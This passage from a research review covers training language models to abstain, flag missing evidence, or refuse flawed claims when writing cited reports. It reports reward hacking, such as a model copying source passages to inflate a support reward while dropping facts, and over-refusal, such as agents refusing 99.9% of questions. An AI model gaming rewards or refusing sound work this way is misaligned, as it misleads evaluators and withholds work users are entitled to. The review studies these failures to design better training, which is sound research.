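A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small separate predictor to stop its responses early. In another paper called *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stop a response when its predicted chance of success drops below a set value. On hard mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy on the answers it still gave from 16% to 64%, but only by withholding 90% of its answers. The model therefore gave about six correct answers per hundred problems, down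 from 16.

### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

Puzzles and missing variables have definite answers, but a drafting model has to judge whether its notes justify a claim. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) comes closest to that task. The models received causal claims with a flaw in the evidence, such as a survey that many people didn't answer. The prompt told them to act on the analysis, without inviting them to question it. A library version might ask for a press release based on a survey of people who were in the branch at ten at night, all of whom said late opening helped them.

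Yin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a model judge and a penalty for rejecting sound claims. As a control, Yin trained another copy the same way but with claims and answers paired at random.

| Model | Correctly refused flawed claims (40 items) | Wrongly refused sound claims (281 items) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| After training | 100% | 1.1% |
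| Trained on scrambled pairs | 5% | 91.1% |

The trained model also named the specific flaw in each case. No other model in this section combines so many correct refusals with so few wrong ones, but there are several reasons for caution. Language models rated the refusals in two sessions, Yin didn't record which models, and no human expert checked the ratings. The 1.1% figure came from an automatic judge, and that kind of judge had rated 56% of the scrambled model's refusals correct, compared with 5% in the language model sessions. Only five of the 281 sound claims came from outside the distribution of the training data. The study has one author, and the raw outputs are not public.

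All of the measured improvement came from the supervised examples. After fine-tuning alone, the model already refused all 40 flawed claims, so reinforcement learning could not raise the score further. Even before training, the model correctly refused 75% to 85% of flawed claims when the prompt explicitly asked whether the claim held. A pipeline could use this ability without any training by running the separate sufficiency check described in the previous section.

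### Citation rewards for report writers

Developers train models to write long cited reports, but they usually reward citations rather than flagged gaps. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a typical design. Software splits the report into claims. If a claim has a citation, a judge scores the source's support as 1, 0.5 or 0, and its relevance as 1 or 0. If a claim has no citation, the judge scores support as 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses almost the same rules and averages the claims' F1 scores. It specifies that transitions, summaries and reasoning steps need no citation, so these get full marks.

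This has an advantage over measures that check only the existing citations, because an uncited factual claim can lower the model's score. The exemption could still allow generic prose to score well. The earlier library report has 12 supported sentences and eight generic ones. If the judge decides that the eight need citations, the average is 12/20, or 60%. If it accepts them as summaries, the average is 100%. Generic sentences could also offset errors in the score. A draft with 12 cited sentences, six of them unsupported, averages 50%, and adding eight exempt sentences raises that to 14/20, or 70%. This follows from the scoring rule, but nobody has shown that models trained this way exploit the exemption.

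Other systems close some of these loopholes:

- *Thomson* (2026) extracts claims from whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, to discourage padding with unsupported or tangential claims. It checks claims against the sources and against one another. The second check could help with topic sentences, though two unsupported claims might also appear to support each other.
- *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) scores each paragraph for whether its claims agree with its citations. It also compares the citations with a reference set, and a single invented one reduces that score to zero. A paragraph may have between 0 and 12 citations, so a paragraph with none is within the limit.
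- *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on training agents to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes reports with more than 3.5 citations per source to prevent citation stuffing.
- *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a test that each part of a response is both necessary and correct, because models had learned to exploit rewards for covering a checklist. A generic sentence about the library's impact might still pass if "discusses impact" is on the checklist and the grader thinks the sentence is true.

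Pham and colleagues offer the most direct evidence of how a support reward changes a model's writing. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. The model raised its reward from 87.1 to 98.9 by copying. The copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and it included 27.6% of the expected facts, down from 45.5%.

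Part of the problem was that GRPO scores a whole answer at once, so an empty sentence in a good answer gets the same boost as the informative ones. Pham and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something the question doesn't already imply, and the passages support it. They trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets. At the median, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. Two model judges rated the answers about as good overall as before training.

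This is a strong result against generic prose, but the same rule could discourage models from flagging gaps. "The search found no data on evening visits" would usually earn no credit, because the retrieved passages don't describe the search. The model would then learn to drop the sentence along with the filler. If the notes record the failed search, as the previous section recommends, they support the flag, which can then earn credit like any other sentence.

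### How models could game these rewards

Researchers have already seen models exploit some of the rewards in this section. Other routes are likely, given how the scores work.

If flags earn points and false flags aren't penalized, a model scores best by flagging constantly. The extreme case is Zhang, Fan and colleagues' agents that refused 99.9% of questions. Removing Abstain-R1's penalty for wrongly abstaining raised its rate of wrongful abstention from 20.4% to 36.2%. Developers can limit this by training on plenty of questions that the notes do answer and deducting points for each unnecessary flag.

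Rewarding a model for flagging gaps can teach it to write uninformative flags. A base reward for any admission of ignorance, such as the 0.3 in Abstain-R1, also rewards "more research is needed" if the checker accepts that as an admission. The larger reward for naming what is missing helps only if the checker is strict, because a model can learn to list everything that might be missing if one correct item is enough.

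A penalty for errors makes a precise claim riskier than a vague one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a model that, early in the experiments, flagged a gap and then wrote generic prose anyway. Asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it said that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. For a library, the equivalent would be to admit that nobody has counted the visitors and then write three paragraphs on why libraries matter.

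The SURE reward deducts points for reasoning after the first mention of missing information. A model could avoid the deduction by postponing the mention instead of stopping sooner. The researchers checked for this and found that the trained models mentioned the gap at about the same point as before training, or earlier.

PIC-LM's training and most citation rewards don't penalize a model for omitting a difficult section. A report on the library trial could get a perfect score without mentioning results.

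### From a short question to one missing paragraph

The studies differ in what they count as a gap and in what they teach the model to do about it.

| Training method | What was missing | Response it rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIC-LM | Claims that the researchers had removed | Leave them out |
| Abstain-R1 | Information needed to settle the question | Refuse and say what is missing |
| AWA-RL | Often nothing, but the model usually failed | Refuse |
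| SURE | Mostly a number or other necessary detail | Abstain and stop reasoning |
| Guan and colleagues | Nothing, but the puzzle was too hard | Say that it couldn't find a solution |
| Yin | Good grounds for a causal claim | Refuse to act on it |

None of these methods directly trained models to write nine supported sections of a report and say in the tenth that the evidence is missing. A report writer has to do this rather than refuse the whole task or silently drop the section. The models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters in the main experiments, and most of the questions had short answers.

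The evidence on transfer is mixed even between sets of short questions. Abstain-R1's rate of correct abstention rose by 58.7 points on its main test but by only 10.1 and 9.1 points on two benchmarks it had not trained on. It had less room to improve on one, since the untrained model already abstained on 82.3% of the unanswerable questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang say it is unclear how well the behaviour carries over to open-ended tasks.

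The rate of false flags also matters more in a report, because most sections usually have evidence. Suppose an outline contains 40 questions and the notes fail to answer two of them. At Abstain-R1's rates, a model would flag, on average, 1.4 of the two real gaps and about eight of the 38 questions that the notes do answer. Only about one flag in seven would be right. At the rates Yin reports, the model would flag both gaps and raise a false flag in fewer than half of such reports. Developers should measure false flags on reports with realistic proportions of gaps, because a test set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions makes a model that flags poorly look useful.

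A better training set could combine He and colleagues' method of removing claims with a reward for useful flags. A developer would take reports whose notes support every section, remove all the notes that bear on one outline question, and have the model draft the report again. The score would apply to each outline question separately:

| What the draft does | Notes contain the evidence | Notes are silent |
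| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a supported claim | 1 | Not possible |
| Says specifically what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| Makes an unsupported claim | −3 | −3 |
| Leaves the question out | −1 | −1 |

These values are an untested proposal. If a model estimates a probability g that the notes lack the answer, answering has an expected score of 1 − 4g and flagging has one of 2g − 1, assuming that the model answers correctly when the evidence is there. It should therefore flag the gap once g passes one-third. On a ten-question report with one gap, a model that flags everything scores −8, one that leaves everything out scores −10, and one that handles every question correctly scores 10. Generic text earns −3 only if the checker marks it as unsupported, so the checker needs testing on generic sentences before it is used for training.

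Developers also need to check the deletions. If they remove the note about visitor numbers but leave another that lets a careful reader work them out, the training data will mark a supported sentence as wrong and reward a false flag. A few such mistakes may do little harm, but Yin's model trained on scrambled pairs, where the labels didn't match the evidence, rejected 91% of sound claims.
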